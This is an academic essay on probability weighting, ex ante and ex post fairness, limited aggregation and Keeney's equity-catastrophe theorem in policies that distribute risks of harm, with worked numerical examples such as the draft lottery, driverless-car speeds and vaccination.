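Heidari and colleagues compare only policies with the same expected harm. Without that restriction, the sum gives alarming results. A lottery that kills one of 100 people scores 6.73, while killing six named people scores 6, so anyone choosing the lower score would kill five more people to spare the rest a 1% risk.

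### The draft, a toxic dump and two executioners

Heidari and colleagues call their analysis interpretive. They offer it as a possible explanation of policies that expected harm can't account for, and they don't recommend the coin toss. Their main example is the US military draft. Men once knew only that the army could call them up at any time between the ages of 18 and 26, and the Selective Service System, the agency that runs the draft, has described that long uncertainty as a drawback. Under the later system, men faced the highest risk in the year they were 20, when a lottery by birthday decided the order, and a lower risk in each year after that.

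Suppose there are 100 men of each age from 18 to 25 and the army needs 40. If all 800 share the risk equally, each has a 5% chance and the weights add up to 104. If the army takes all 40 from the 20-year-olds, each of them has a 40% chance and the weights add up to 39. The perceived harm falls by more than half, even though the same number of men go.

This matches the direction of the reform, but there is a simpler explanation. Every man turns 20 once, so if the draft continues from year to year, his chance of serving at some point hardly changes, though he finds out earlier. The model doesn't include time, so it can't distinguish concentrating a risk on fewer people from settling the same risk sooner.

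The second example, adapted from the biologist Robert Sapolsky, is about toxic waste. A company can bury the waste beside a remote house, killing the three people who live there, spread it over a community where three deaths are likely, or vent it over a city of three million, giving each resident a one-in-a-million risk. Heidari and colleagues say that the middle option can have the lowest perceived harm for some choices of parameters. With the function used here, that happens only if the community has between four and eight members, because spreading the risk lowers the total only while each person's risk stays above 37%. A community of 300, with a 1% risk each, scores 20, compared with 3 for the three people in the house.

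The closest fit is the lethal injection machines that some US states used. Each had two sets of syringes and two switches, which two people operated at the same moment. A computer chose at random which set went into the prisoner and then erased the record. If the harm is the guilt of having killed someone, each operator has a one-half chance of it, exactly as in the theorem. The operators never learn which of them killed the prisoner, whereas Bob and Chloe soon find out who lost the toss.

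None of this tests whether people add up weighted risks, and Heidari and colleagues say that establishing the role of probability weighting in any actual policy would take far more empirical work.

They also apply the model to benefits, where a policymaker wants the sum of the weights to be as large as possible. A small amount of benefit then has the largest total weight when it is offered as a lottery open to everyone, because a 1% chance of winning feels like 6.7%. The model gives conflicting answers when the same choice can be described as distributing either harms or benefits. For example, assigning one unit of harm among 100 people is the same as assigning 99 exemptions from it. If Bob is certain to be harmed, the other 99 people are certain to be exempt, and the weights add up to 99. If Bob and Chloe toss a coin to decide who is harmed, the total is 98 + 0.91 = 98.91. The coin toss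 is better than singling out Bob when harms are counted, but worse when exemptions are counted.

### Cutting one risk into two

Weighting contexts rather than people makes the result depend on the description in another way. Suppose the policymaker draws a number from 1 to 100. Under the first policy the harm falls on Bob whatever the number is. Under the second it falls on Bob if the number is 50 or less and on Chloe otherwise. Under the third it falls on the person who holds that number. A single model that covers all three policies needs 100 equally likely contexts, one for each number. If the harm to whoever suffers it is 1, the two formulas give these totals:

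| Policy | Weighting each person's risk | Weighting each context |
|---|---|---|
| Bob for certain | 1.00 | 6.73 |
| Bob or Chloe | 0.91 | 6.73 |
| Anyone | 6.73 | 6.73 |

Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, a harm of 1 that is certain to occur therefore counts as 6.73, and the differences that Heidari and colleagues wanted to explain disappear. If the policymaker tosses a coin instead of drawing a number, the model needs only two contexts, and the second policy scores 0.91 again.

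The weights of two small probabilities add up to more than the weight of their sum. A context with a probability of 1% has a weight of 0.067. If the modeller splits it into two contexts of 0.5% each by adding an irrelevant fact, such as whether it is raining, their combined weight is 0.104. The weighted harm rises by more than half, even though the risk has not changed.

Weighting probabilities before adding can therefore make a safer policy score worse. Suppose a 1% chance gets a weight of 0.067 and a 0.5% chance gets a weight of 0.052. A policy with a 1% chance of a harm of 10 then has a weighted harm of 0.067 × 10 = 0.67. A second policy, with a 0.5% chance of a harm of 10 and a 0.5% chance of a harm of 9, has a weighted harm of 0.052 × 10 + 0.052 × 9 = 0.99, although it is as good as the first in every case and better in some. Choosing the first policy violates stochastic dominance, the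 principle that we should not choose an option if, compared with an alternative, it has at least as high a chance of reaching or exceeding every level of harm and a higher chance for some level.

The 1979 version of prospect theory had the same flaw because it also weighted each outcome's probability separately. Kahneman and Tversky added an editing stage, in which people discard any dominated options they notice before weighting probabilities. This removed the violations of dominance but allowed circular preferences. *On the Intuition of Rank-Dependent Utility* (Diecidue and Wakker, 2001) treats violations like these as a reason to call a decision model mathematically unsound.

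The economist John Quiggin found a better repair in 1982, known as rank-dependent utility. The idea is to rank the outcomes first and to apply w to the chance of doing at least that badly. Ranking harms from the worst down, the decision weight of each one is

w(chance of this harm or a worse one) − w(chance of a worse one)

In the safer policy, the harm of 10 keeps its weight of 0.052, and the harm of 9 gets w(0.01) − w(0.005) = 0.067 − 0.052 = 0.015. The weighted harm is 0.52 + 0.14 = 0.66, just below the other policy's 0.67, as it should be. Splitting a context no longer matters, because the weights of the two halves add up to the weight of the whole. Tversky and Kahneman adopted the method in 1992 for cumulative prospect theory, a revised version of their theory, and *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) still gives as the reason for using it that it removes dominance violations.

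Beckers and colleagues could adopt it too. If they ranked each person's possible harms before weighting them, their formula would match that of Heidari and colleagues whenever the harm is all or nothing, and a certain harm of 1 would count as 1. This change wouldn't settle whether to count harms or exemptions. *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2025) explains that the revised theory splits outcomes into gains and losses relative to the status quo and uses a separate weighting function for each. Applying it still requires deciding where losses begin, which is the problem of choosing a default.

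A formula that violates dominance may describe real people's choices better than one corrected to avoid this. According to *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (2026), experiments show that choices depend on the number of outcomes and on how a lottery is described, and a field study found that people buy simple yes-or-no bets even when a better bet is available for less. A formula that never violates dominance can't reproduce these choices, so whether violating dominance is a defect depends on whether the formula is meant to predict choices or guide them.

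### A million to one, a billion times

Beckers and colleagues introduce weighting to explain a choice about driverless cars. In their example, the chance of a fatal crash on any trip is 1 in 1,000,000 at the speed limit and 1 in 2,000,000 at 80% of the limit. Most people drive at the limit and want a driverless car that does the same, even after hearing these figures. The manufacturer has to pick one speed for all its cars.

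A quick, safe trip has a utility of 1, a slower safe trip 0.9 and a fatal crash −1,000,000. The default is 1. There are three contexts:

| What would happen | Probability | Harm at the limit | Harm at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crash at either speed | 999,999 in 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.1 |
| A crash only at the limit | 1 in 2,000,000 | 1,000,000.9 | 0 |
| A crash at either speed | 1 in 2,000,000 | 0 | 0 |

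The last row has no harm because neither speed would have saved the passenger. The expected harm is about 0.5 at the limit and 0.1 at the lower speed, so the slower car is better. To match what people want, Beckers and colleagues set w to 0 for the two tiny probabilities and to 1 for the large one. The weighted harm is then 0 at the limit and 0.1 at the lower speed, which favours the faster car.

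Prelec's function has the opposite effect. It turns 1 in 2,000,000 into about 1 in 300, which raises the weighted harm of driving at the limit to about 3,400 and makes the faster car look terrible. Neither figure has much evidence behind it. *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* points out that nobody has measured weights for probabilities below 1%. Its extrapolations for a one-in-a-million chance range from 0.002, based on typical values in an earlier experiment, to 0.03, based on that experiment's most extreme participant.

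Probability weighting may not be needed to explain why passengers choose the faster car. The extra 1 in 2,000,000 risk of death outweighs the time saved only if a death is more than 200,000 units worse than a safe trip. Passengers who think a death is less bad than that, relative to losing a little time on every journey, will choose the faster car without distorting the probabilities. Beckers and colleagues chose −1,000,000 as the value of a death for their example and don't derive it from anyone's choices.

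The manufacturer is choosing for a billion trips, over which about 1,000 people would die at the limit and about 500 at the lower speed. The difference will almost certainly be close to 500, because chance moves each total by only a few dozen. Which car these figures favor depends on whether the manufacturer weights the probabilities before or after adding up the trips. If it sets the tiny probability of a death to zero for each trip and then adds, the extra deaths count for nothing. If it first works out the consequences for all the trips together, it faces a near certainty of about 500 extra deaths, which no reasonable weighting function would ignore.

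Ranking outcomes before weighting them doesn't help, because it removes inconsistencies within one choice, and these come from dividing one policy into many choices. Even a single passenger can run into them. If she makes three trips a day for 50 years, she takes about 55,000 trips, with a 5.3% chance of a fatal crash at the limit and 2.7% at the lower speed. She might ignore one chance in two million on each trip and still be unwilling to accept the difference between those two lifetime risks. With ordinary expected harm, the total for the billion trips is a billion times the figure for one, so there is no need to choose between weighting each trip and weighting the whole policy.

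### Rare events that people see and rare events they read about

People seem to ignore some small probabilities and exaggerate others, which Beckers and colleagues note that Tversky and Kahneman observed in 1979. Beckers and colleagues suggest that whether people neglect or overweight a risk depends on how they learned about it, and they use this idea in their reply to Norcross's circle of headaches and deaths.

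The evidence comes from Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. They gave 100 students in Israel choices between gambles for small amounts of money. Half of the students read the payoffs and probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press them as often as they liked to see what each paid, before choosing one to play for real. These are four of the six choices:

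| First option | Second option | Chose the first after reading the odds | Chose the first after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |

In the last row, most students who read the odds accepted a small loss to avoid the rare large one, while most of those who sampled took the gamble. Across all six choices, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction we would expect if people underweight rare outcomes when they learn the odds from experience.

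This is partly because students sampled only about 15 times per problem, and small samples usually contain too few rare events. In the second problem in the table, 18 of the 25 students who sampled never saw the prize of 32. Driving is an extreme case because no living driver's experience includes their own death in a crash.

If sampling error were the whole explanation, people would be correctly weighting what they had seen, and only their sample would be misleading. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that the underweighting goes beyond sampling error. *The Experience-Experience Gap* found signs that the weighting depends on whether people get to learn the full range of outcomes, rather than on whether they learn by experience. The cause matters for policy because better statistics would make up for a bad sample but might not correct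 a real difference in weighting.

Later work has also found a smaller effect. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, report average differences of 18.7 percentage points when one option is safe and 7 points when both are risky. They stress that people only choose *as if* they gave rare events too little weight, and that the weight is too little relative to the true probabilities, not to what people saw. *Experience and rationality under risk* likewise distinguishes a difference in choices from a difference in the weighting function. *Decomposing Intolerance of Uncertainty* estimated that function on a scale where 1 means no distortion, and found 0.43 for described risks and 0.71 for experienced ones. On those figures, experience made people's weights more accurate but didn't reverse the distortion or reduce the weight of small probabilities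 to zero.

Beckers and colleagues add that a recent disaster can turn underweighting into overweighting. Their example is the year after the 11 September 2001 attacks, when many Americans drove instead of flying. Gigerenzer (*Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, 2006) found that traffic on rural interstate highways rose by 5.2% in the first three months after the attacks, compared with about 1% before them. Fatal crashes stayed above their usual level for 12 months. He estimated that 1,595 people died on the road because they or others were avoiding planes, about six times the number of passengers killed on the four hijacked flights.

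The size of that toll is uncertain. Sivak and Flannagan, in *Consequences for road traffic fatalities of the reduction in flying*, used a different baseline and raised Gigerenzer's earlier estimate for the first three months from 353 deaths to 1,018. A critique, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, raises the possibility of an ecological fallacy, because national totals can't show that the people who stopped flying were the ones who drove more. Gigerenzer warns that such a study can't rule out every other explanation, and new security checks had also made flying less convenient. After the 2004 bombing of commuter trains in Madrid, Spaniards avoided trains for two months, but they didn't drive more and road deaths fell.

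A bad experience can also take time to raise the weight people give to a risk. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) reports that in experiments with repeated choices, people become less sensitive to a rare event for about three rounds after it happens, and their sensitivity then climbs to a peak after 12 to 15 rounds. A planner who wanted to use the public's weights would need to know what people had read, what they had lived through and how long ago.

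### Should policy follow the weights?

Heidari and colleagues describe the disagreement on this without taking a side. Some experts think it foolish to base policy on misunderstandings. Others reply that people benefit psychologically from protection even when the risks are imaginary, and that a government may reasonably count this benefit.

The second view makes sense if w(p) measures worry. When 100 people each face a 1% risk, one will die and all 100 will worry, so perhaps the 6.73 is one death plus worry equivalent to 5.73 deaths. Each person's worry would then equal about 6% of a death, which seems high for a brief wait but might be reasonable for years of eligibility for the draft. But the coin toss doesn't fit this reading, because it scores only 0.91 even though one person certainly dies and two people have surely worried. A planner who cares about worry could measure it and add it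 as a separate harm, without weighting the probability of death.

Beckers and colleagues defend the opposite distortion, underweighting familiar risks. They suspect that people do this partly because the activities behind those risks are part of a normal life, and that people may reasonably accept more risk from driving than from a gas leak. They conclude that a policymaker has to balance what people do against what they ought to do, and that it would be wrong to assume people always overweight small risks. The preference they describe is reasonable, but it is a reason to put a high value on being able to drive. Including that value in the utilities lets anyone compare it with the 500 deaths, while setting the risk to zero hides the comparison.

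The reason people weight probabilities as they do also matters. Peters, Adamou and colleagues (2020), in *What are we weighting for?*, show that people can overweight rare events because they have to estimate probabilities from a limited record, while the researcher knows the true ones. Such caution is sensible for a new hazard with little data, but it gives a planner with good accident statistics no reason to exaggerate the risk of driving.

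Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, suggests that much apparent probability weighting is instead error in handling a complicated description. He found the same pattern when people valued payments that only looked like lotteries, such as 10% of $25 paid for certain. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions Under Risk Are Decisions Under Complexity Comment*, reanalysed his data and found that the result came from the 75% of participants who had made mistakes on the comprehension questions. Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, replies that the pattern remains among the other 25% in the average, rather than the median. If Oprea is right, governments have little reason to defer to these weights, since they don't express anyone's actual attitude to risk.

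Tversky and Kahneman meant their weights as a description of how people choose, not as advice. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986) they call dominance and the principle that the way options are described shouldn't affect the choice "normatively essential but descriptively invalid". But some designers now build such weights in on purpose. *When Information is Worth the Risk* (2026) describes using Prelec's function to rank the paths open to a robot exploring dangerous ground. The function changes only the value the robot assigns to information and risk, not its probability estimates. This is a legitimate way to give a machine a cautious or bold attitude, as long as someone has chosen the attitude deliberately and checked its total effect over many journeys.

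A government can also try to change the weights. Gigerenzer would tell the public that driving 12 miles carries about the same risk of death as a nonstop flight. He accepts that this won't change everyone's behaviour, but he thinks it would help people understand and control their first reaction.

Using people's own probability weights would also require choosing whose weights to use. In an example from Hertwig and colleagues, parents read that a childhood vaccine causes seizures in about 1 child in 14,000, while their doctor has given it for years and has probably never seen a case. The parents may give the risk too much weight and the doctor too little. A health service that vaccinates 1.4 million children can expect about 100 seizures whichever weights it uses, and has to compare that number with the illness the vaccine prevents.

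## Equal chances, unequal outcomes and the risk of catastrophe

Many people prefer a lottery that kills one of 100 people to a policy that kills one particular person, although weighting the probabilities made the lottery look much worse. We can match this preference by leaving the probabilities unweighted and giving extra weight to concentrated harm. To do this, we apply a convex function φ, which gets steeper as the harm grows, to each person's harm before adding. If φ(h) = h², doubling the harm to one person quadruples its contribution to the total, while doubling the number of people harmed equally only doubles the total.

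We also have to decide when to apply φ. An ex ante rule judges a policy by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, so it works out everyone's expected harm first:

φ(expected harm to person 1) + ... + φ(expected harm to person n)

An ex post rule judges the pattern of harms once the outcome is known. It applies φ to the harm each person actually suffers, adds up the results for each possible outcome, and averages last:

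expected value of [φ(harm to person 1) + ... + φ(harm to person n)]

If death is a harm of 1 and φ(h) = h², the totals are:

| Policy | Ex ante rule | Ex post rule |
|---|---|---|
| One certain victim | 1² = 1 | 1 |
| One victim drawn from 100 people | 100 × 0.01² = 0.01 | 1 |

The ex ante rule strongly prefers the lottery. The ex post rule is indifferent, because exactly one person dies either way.

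The ex ante preference can favor options that kill more people. A lottery that kills nine of the 100 people scores 100 × 0.09² = 0.81, so the rule ranks it as less harmful than the certain death of one person, which scores 1. A gentler curve reduces the number of extra deaths the rule allows, but the problem returns in large populations.

### Diamond's coin and Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that leaves little room for φ. Suppose that society's ranking of policies satisfies the axioms of expected utility and the ex ante Pareto principle, on which a policy is better if it gives everyone higher expected utility. Society must then rank policies by a weighted sum of people's expected utilities (summarised in Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2022, *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment*).

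Anyone who uses φ must therefore give up one of the two assumptions. The ex ante rule satisfies the Pareto principle but violates the axioms, and the ex post rule does the reverse.

Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's conclusion in 1967. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, set out his example as three situations in which a coin toss may decide who dies:

| Situation | Heads | Tails |
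|---|---|---|
| A | both live | both die |
| B | only Ann lives | only Bob lives |
| C | only Ann lives | only Ann lives |

The expected number of deaths is one in each situation, so a plain sum ranks them equally. Diamond objects that B is fairer than C, because Bob at least gets a chance.

Harsanyi can reply that the coin changes nothing for someone who doesn't know which of the two people she is. Behind this "veil of ignorance", she has a one-half chance of death in both B and C. Preferring B also breaks the independence axiom, which implies that if Ann's death is exactly as bad as Bob's, tossing a coin to choose between them is just as bad as either. If Bob loses the toss, he is certain to die, as in C, so a planner who follows the ex ante rule has a reason to keep tossing whatever the result.

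The natural answer to this last point is that Bob has already had his chance. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, show how to include this in the description of the outcome. "Bob dies after a fair toss" is then less unfair than "Bob dies and never had a chance", and the planner can prefer B without breaking any axiom. Koch and colleagues defended harm aversion in much the same way, by including what might have happened in the description of each prize.

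Some people deny that a lost chance is worth anything. On the view that Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve call prophylactic, a lottery is fair only because it prevents favouritism, so a planner whom everyone already trusts to be impartial would have no reason to toss a coin.

In practice, governments use both standards. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, observes that democracies usually insist on equal treatment ex post, so Americans with the same income, deductions and exemptions owe the same federal income tax. But Americans have also accepted random tax audits, random calls for jury service and the Vietnam draft lottery, all of which treat people equally only before the draw.

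### Two children and two medicines

The ex post rule has the opposite problem, because it can reject a policy that is better for everyone in expectation, though Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think it is right to do so. In their main case, two children, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them. She can make only one of two medicines, and both children will get it. The first leaves each child with a considerable visual impairment (utility 0.8). The second gives one child perfect sight (utility 1) and leaves the other with a severe impairment (utility 0.65), and each child is equally likely to be the one with perfect sight.

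If we measure harm from perfect sight and again use φ(h) = h², the two rules disagree:

| Medicine | Expected utility for each child | Ex ante rule | Ex post rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.8 | 2 × 0.2² = 0.08 | 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 |
| Gamble | 0.825 | 2 × 0.175² ≈ 0.06 | 0² + 0.35² ≈ 0.12 |

A guardian who cared only about Adam would choose the gamble, and so would one who cared only about Bill. Teresa could tell each child that she had done the best she could for him, given what she knew.

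Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that those guardians agree only because they don't know whom the gamble would favour. Suppose Teresa knew that it would favour Adam. As an egalitarian, she would choose the equal medicine for Bill's sake, since 0.8 and 0.8 is a better pattern than 1 and 0.65. If she knew that the gamble would favour Bill, she would choose the equal medicine for Adam's sake. She therefore knows that with full information she would choose the equal medicine in either case, and it seems irrational to choose anything else now.

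The argument is persuasive for someone who shares Teresa's egalitarianism, but it gives nobody else a reason to change their mind. A follower of Harsanyi would prefer 1 and 0.65 even with full information, because the total is 1.65 rather than 1.6. The argument also doesn't apply if Adam is the only patient, since someone who knew how the gamble would turn out would sometimes choose it and sometimes not. If having had a fair chance makes the worse result less unfair, even an egalitarian might choose the gamble.

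One might also object that if Adam and Bill were adults, Teresa should respect their wish to gamble. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve answer that autonomy covers only choices a person has a right to make, and the medicine belongs to Teresa. This answer is more convincing for a stranger with medicine to give away than for a doctor, whose patients have asked her to act in their expected interest.

Their real example falls between the two. In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended against routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49 because it judged that, for each woman, the expected harms, such as the distress of false alarms, modestly outweighed the expected benefits. Routine screening would have prevented some early deaths, helping women who would otherwise end up among the worst off. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think public officials should give those women extra weight, though they accept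 that a doctor shouldn't advise a patient to have a test that is bad for her in expectation.

### Vaccinating 100 million children

Philosophers who limit aggregation disagree about risk in the same way. They add up harms only when these are serious enough compared with the harm on the other side, so they must decide whether a tiny risk of death counts as a tiny harm or as a death.

*Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis, 2024) discusses a standard case. A vaccine would protect 100 million children from a serious but non-fatal disease and give each child an independent one-in-a-million risk of death. About 100 children would die, and the chance that none would is practically zero.

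On the ex ante view, which Johann Frick defends, the programme may go ahead because the vaccine improves every child's prospects, so nobody has a complaint. On the ex post view, we treat the deaths as we would if we knew who the victims were. The programme then looks wrong if the disease is too mild to be weighed against a death, because no number of cases could outweigh even one death. If the disease is serious enough, the programme can be permissible on this view too.

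The difficulty extends well beyond vaccines. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes it as a dilemma for contractualism, the theory that an act is right only if we can justify it to each person. If people may base their objections on actual outcomes, it is hard to justify the risks that most public policies create. If they may use only expected outcomes, it's unclear how the theory differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

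A defender of the ex post view can say that vaccination was never in the interests of the children who die, and that their real interests matter more than how things looked beforehand. Another reply is that people who expect to gain from a package of benefits and risks would withdraw their objections to it. Given these replies, Francis thinks the vaccine case is not decisive.

If the risk was justifiable to every child, the ex ante view has trouble explaining why the government owes compensation to the parents of a child who dies. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism can't explain why the victims of useful but risky practices should receive reasonable compensation.

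### One named person or 800 strangers

Francis regards a different objection to the ex ante view as decisive. A random draw will select 800 of eight million New Yorkers to die. We can save those 800 or save Ted, a Californian who will otherwise certainly die. Each New Yorker has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, which seems too small to be relevant to Ted's certain death. The ex ante view therefore tells us to save Ted and let 800 people die. (The rule with φ(h) = h² agrees, because it gives the New Yorkers a total of 0.08 and Ted a total of 1.)

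Frick replies that complaints are only one part of morality. We also have reasons to make people better off, and these can favour the 800. Francis answers that we can't just add these reasons up, because then we should cure enough headaches instead of saving a life. They need their own limits on aggregation under risk. But a theory that sets those limits correctly can handle the whole problem without ex ante complaints.

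That seems right about saving lives. Frick could still want to count ex ante complaints in cases like Diamond's, where the number of deaths is the same and only the chances differ.

In another of Francis's cases, we can either eliminate a 1 in 10,000 chance that all eight million New Yorkers will die or save 100 Texans who will otherwise certainly die. Eliminating the risk would save 800 people in expectation. The ex ante view favours the Texans because each New Yorker's risk is small, and many ex post views favour them because probably nobody in New York will die. Francis argues that both are wrong, and that even a small risk of death should count when weighed against a certain death.

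This saves the larger expected number, but Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, points out an odd consequence of treating every risk of death as relevant. Suppose we can save either of two dying people, and saving one of them requires an ambulance, which puts somebody at a tiny risk of a fatal accident. If that risk is relevant, it breaks the tie, and we must save the person who doesn't need the ambulance. Most people would say that such a small risk shouldn't decide who lives.

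Horton's objection to limited aggregation also relies on risk, and Dougherty's antidote case shows why such cases are difficult. On an ex ante view, the doctor may give every patient the slightly riskier antidote, because it is in each patient's interest. An ex post view can rule this out, but only by denying patients a treatment that each of them would want. Wu's reply, that the problem lies in principles about series of choices, could help defenders of an ex post view explain the refusal. It helps defenders of the ex ante view less, because they allow the whole policy even as a single decision.

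### Dust, a wheel and guns

Whether a risk should count as a death may also depend on what decides who dies. Steuwer examines a series of cases by Michael Otsuka, from Otsuka (2015), in *Risking life and limb*, and adds a fourth. In each, a government has to stop a deadly comet. One way of doing so will cost Bob Johnson, who lives in Florida, a leg. The other puts 40 million Californians at risk:

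| Case | What decides who dies | Chance that anyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Dust | a genetic condition that one unknown Californian already has | 100% |
| Wheel | a random roulette wheel that kills exactly one person | 100% |
| Guns | 40 million guns, each with an independent 1 in 40 million chance of firing | 63% |
| Gas (Steuwer's case) | a random reaction that kills everyone or no one | 1 in 40 million |

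In each case, every Californian seems to face a 1 in 40 million risk of death, and the expected number of deaths is one. If we discount each person's complaint by the probability of the harm, Bob's complaint about losing his leg is much stronger than any Californian's, so on the ex ante view we save his leg and let a Californian die. Otsuka thinks Bob should lose his leg in both Dust and Wheel, because a real person will die even though we don't know who.

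Steuwer agrees about Dust but not about Wheel. In Dust, one particular Californian is doomed before we act, and that person has a full complaint against dying even though nobody can identify them. In Wheel, nobody is doomed in advance, so there are only 40 million small complaints. Gelman and Mikhaeil made the same distinction between the snakebite victims, whose genes determined the outcome, and the roulette player.

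Frick, by contrast, would treat even Dust as a case of many small risks if finding the victim would be impossible or too burdensome. Steuwer objects with an example about two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric, who have different diseases and must get the same treatment. The doctor doesn't know who has which disease, so if she thinks of them by name, each has a 50% chance of either disease and their interests look identical. But she can see that the treatment will help one at the expense of the other if she thinks of them as "the patient with disease x" and "the patient with disease y". Steuwer thinks she shouldn't deceive herself by using the names.

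The story adapts a case from the philosopher Anna Mahtani. Her paper *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the principle isn't completely defined, and that one way of completing it makes it equivalent to a version of utilitarianism. This also matters for Harsanyi's theorem, because the principle is one of its two assumptions.

Steuwer's view is hard to apply to the vaccine. About 100 children have a full complaint against the programme if the deaths come from an undiscovered gene, but none do if the deaths come from pure chance inside the body. Health officials rarely know which is true, and it seems strange that parents should need a geneticist's findings to know whether the programme was wrong.

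Guns and Gas are a problem for the ex post view. On one version, we anticipate a victim's complaint only when somebody is certain to be harmed. A coin toss that will harm either Ann or Bob guarantees a victim, but not if the coin could land on its edge and spare them both. Steuwer replies that such a small difference can't matter so much.

A better version ranks people in each possible outcome from worst off to best off. It then discounts the complaint of whoever holds each rank ("the worst-off Californian", "the second worst-off" and so on) by the chance that the person in that rank is harmed. In Guns, the worst-off Californian has a 63% chance of dying and the second worst-off has a 26% chance. In Gas, the person in each of the 40 million ranks has a 1 in 40 million chance of dying, so every complaint is trivial, although the expected loss is still one life.

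Defenders of the ex post view could add up those 40 million complaints. But opponents of full aggregation refuse to add up the annoyance of millions of football fans who would miss 15 minutes of a World Cup match if an engineer rescued a man from agonising electric shocks. Steuwer concludes that defenders of an ex post view have to permit the gas, and so they neglect some statistical lives too.

### How strong is the pull of a named victim?

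People are more willing to help a particular person than an unknown one, a tendency called the identified-victim effect. It might explain why people want to save Ted, or why they object when a policy singles somebody out. In the best-known experiment, by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), people gave about twice as much to a named seven-year-old girl as to a cause described with statistics.

The effect is weaker than its fame suggests. Lee and Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis found a very weak average correlation (0.05) between identifying a victim and helping. When Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the 2007 experiment with a larger sample, they found no effect. These studies mostly measured donations, so they are weak evidence of how people would choose between Ted and 800 New Yorkers. But they are a reason for caution when someone defends a rule by claiming that everybody feels drawn to the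 identified victim.

Experiments about certain and uncertain victims have also produced conflicting results. In *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (1982), Hammerton and colleagues asked people to compare the certain death of one unidentified person in a group with an independent risk of death for each member. According to Rheinberger and Treich, 100 of 118 people approved of sacrificing one person in 100 rather than giving each a 1% risk. Keller and Sarin later asked 53 people a similar question, and 42 preferred to share the risk.

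### Keeney's theorem

When risks are independent, sharing a fixed total of risk more equally makes the number of deaths more variable. Ralph Keeney's *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) showed that risk equity, a preference for sharing the risk equally, therefore conflicts with catastrophe aversion, a preference for less variation in the number of deaths when the expected number is the same.

Suppose a government can protect two of three people completely and leave the third to die, or give each of them a two-thirds chance of survival. The table shows the probability of each number of deaths, with two further ways in which the equal risks might be linked:

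| Survival chances | 0 deaths | 1 death | 2 deaths | 3 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 each, independent | 8/27 | 12/27 | 6/27 | 1/27 |
| 2/3 each, a lottery picks one victim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 each, all share the same fate | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

The expected number of deaths is one in every row. The unequal plan always kills exactly one person. With equal and independent risks, there is a 7/27 chance (about 26%) that at least two people die, and an 8/27 chance that nobody does.

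The same thing happens whenever we make two independent risks more equal. Suppose one person has a 10% risk of death and another 50%, and we change both to 30%. The chance that both die rises from 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% to 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. The chance that neither dies rises by the same four points, from 45% to 49%, and the chance of exactly one death falls from 50% to 42%. In general, moving an amount δ of risk from the larger risk p₂ to the smaller risk p₁ raises the chance of two deaths and the chance of none each by δ(p₂ − p₁ − δ).

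Keeney's theorem shows that a planner who cares only about the number of deaths, and always prefers more equal risks, must also prefer a wider spread in the number of deaths when the expected number is the same. She would choose an even chance of no deaths or two deaths over one certain death, which makes her preference for equity look like a preference for gambling with lives.

Much of this comes from assuming that only the number of deaths matters. A planner might want equal risks because they are fair, without liking gambles. Keeney and Robert Winkler later separated the fairness of the process from the distribution of deaths in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (1985), and included both, along with the loss of life, in a single utility model.

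### Linked risks

The third row of the table shows another solution. A lottery picks exactly one of the three people to die, so each has a two-thirds chance of survival. The planner gives everyone equal chances without risking a catastrophe, because one person's death guarantees that the other two survive.

*Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2018) extends Keeney's analysis to risks that depend on each other. Rheinberger and Treich explain that the conflict remains if moving risk from a more exposed person to a less exposed one doesn't reduce the correlation between their risks. The lottery avoids the conflict because it makes the risks negatively correlated.

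That solution works for drafting soldiers, but not for earthquakes. A government that strengthens buildings can choose how likely each one is to collapse, but it can't arrange for exactly one to collapse, and it may not know how likely they are to collapse together. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (Blanchet, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when that likelihood is completely unknown.

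Blanchet and colleagues consider every distribution of the total number of deaths that is consistent with the individual risks. In the three-person example, the unequal plan allows only one distribution, in which exactly one person is certain to die. Equal survival chances of two-thirds allow many, including the last three rows of the table. They prove that, in general, one allocation is at least as equal as another exactly when it allows every distribution of deaths that the other does, and that it allows more unless the two contain the same set of risks.

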